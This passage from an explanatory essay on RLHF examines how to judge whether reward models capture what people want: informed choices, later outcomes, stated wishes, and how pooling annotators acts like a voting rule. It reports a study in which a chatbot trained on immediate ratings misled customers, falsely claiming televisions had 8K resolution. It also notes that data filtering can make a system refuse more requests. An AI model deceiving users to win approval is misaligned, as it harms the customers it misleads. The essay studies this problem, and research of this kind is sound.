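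One possible standard is choices with real stakes. Annotators usually get paid whichever answer they choose, while a user who spends money or time on an answer has a reason to choose carefully. Using such choices as a standard assumes that errors come from a lack of effort, but the pedestrian looks the wrong way even with their life at stake.

**Full information.** In the example of accuracy and tone, the developer could tell a new group of annotators which statements are false. The original reward model predicts that 73% will still choose the confident, wrong answer over the accurate one. If only 12% do, the effect of tone has disappeared, which strongly supports the account in which annotators wanted only accuracy. This assumes that the added facts are correct, that the developer did not select them to favour one answer, and that the new group wasn't just trying to please the developer.

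**Time to reflect.** More time may help annotators notice errors and padding. It is less clear that slower judgments are better for a joke or a poem. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about choices over time. Some people trust a decision made in advance because temptation can't distort it, while others think only someone in the moment can appreciate what is on offer.

**Later outcomes.** In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give better feedback once they know how a decision turned out. They trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see all of a product's features. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

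When the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the ratings were given after a simulated outcome, both satisfaction and the true score improved. A language model played the customers during training, but chatbots trained on the later ratings also did better in a separate study with people.

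This is the most direct demonstration here that pleasing people differs from serving them. The researchers could show it because they had defined what each customer needed. Many AI answers have no outcome that is so easy to score. A poem, for example, may have no outcome beyond the reader's reaction.

**Stated wishes.** A developer could ask people to describe what they want and check whether the reward model agrees. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent given people's written instructions with one given their past choices. The first predicted 71% of their later choices and the second 74%, mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. Past choices seemed to help most for people whose choices departed furthest from the standard economic theory of rational choice. If those departures are mistakes, an agent that predicts them better might serve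 these people worse. The comparison can't show whether it does, because it again uses choices as the standard.

Some economists would rather measure well-being directly. Bernheim argues that this approach has serious conceptual difficulties of its own.

A developer who accepts one of these standards can use it in the earlier tests, for example by checking whether a reward model fitted to ordinary choices predicts informed ones. A failure would show that the reward model departs from what people choose when they know more. To conclude that it also departs from what they intended, the developer still has to assume that informed choices are closer to their intentions.

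### Whose preferences?

Even if we knew exactly what each person wants, that would not determine what a shared policy should do. Rawat points out that fitting a reward model to the pooled judgments of unrepresentative contractors implicitly applies a rule for combining preferences, and that the result is not society's preference. The standard model can behave like a Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by how often each beats the others.

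Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because B beats C every time. A Bradley–Terry model will therefore score B highest. If the developer had never collected answer C, a model trained on the same people's choices would have scored A highest.

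Either result is defensible. Choosing A respects the majority, while choosing B means nobody gets their least favourite answer. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness criteria at once. More annotations would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help the developer choose a rule.

The choice of annotators matters for the same reason. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts. Even so, a systematic difference between annotators can change the verdict on a borderline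 prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses are real preferences before asking how to combine them. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because the annotators the researchers classed as more consistent also rated prompts as more harmful. A developer who removed the less consistent annotators to get cleaner data would also make the AI system refuse more requests.
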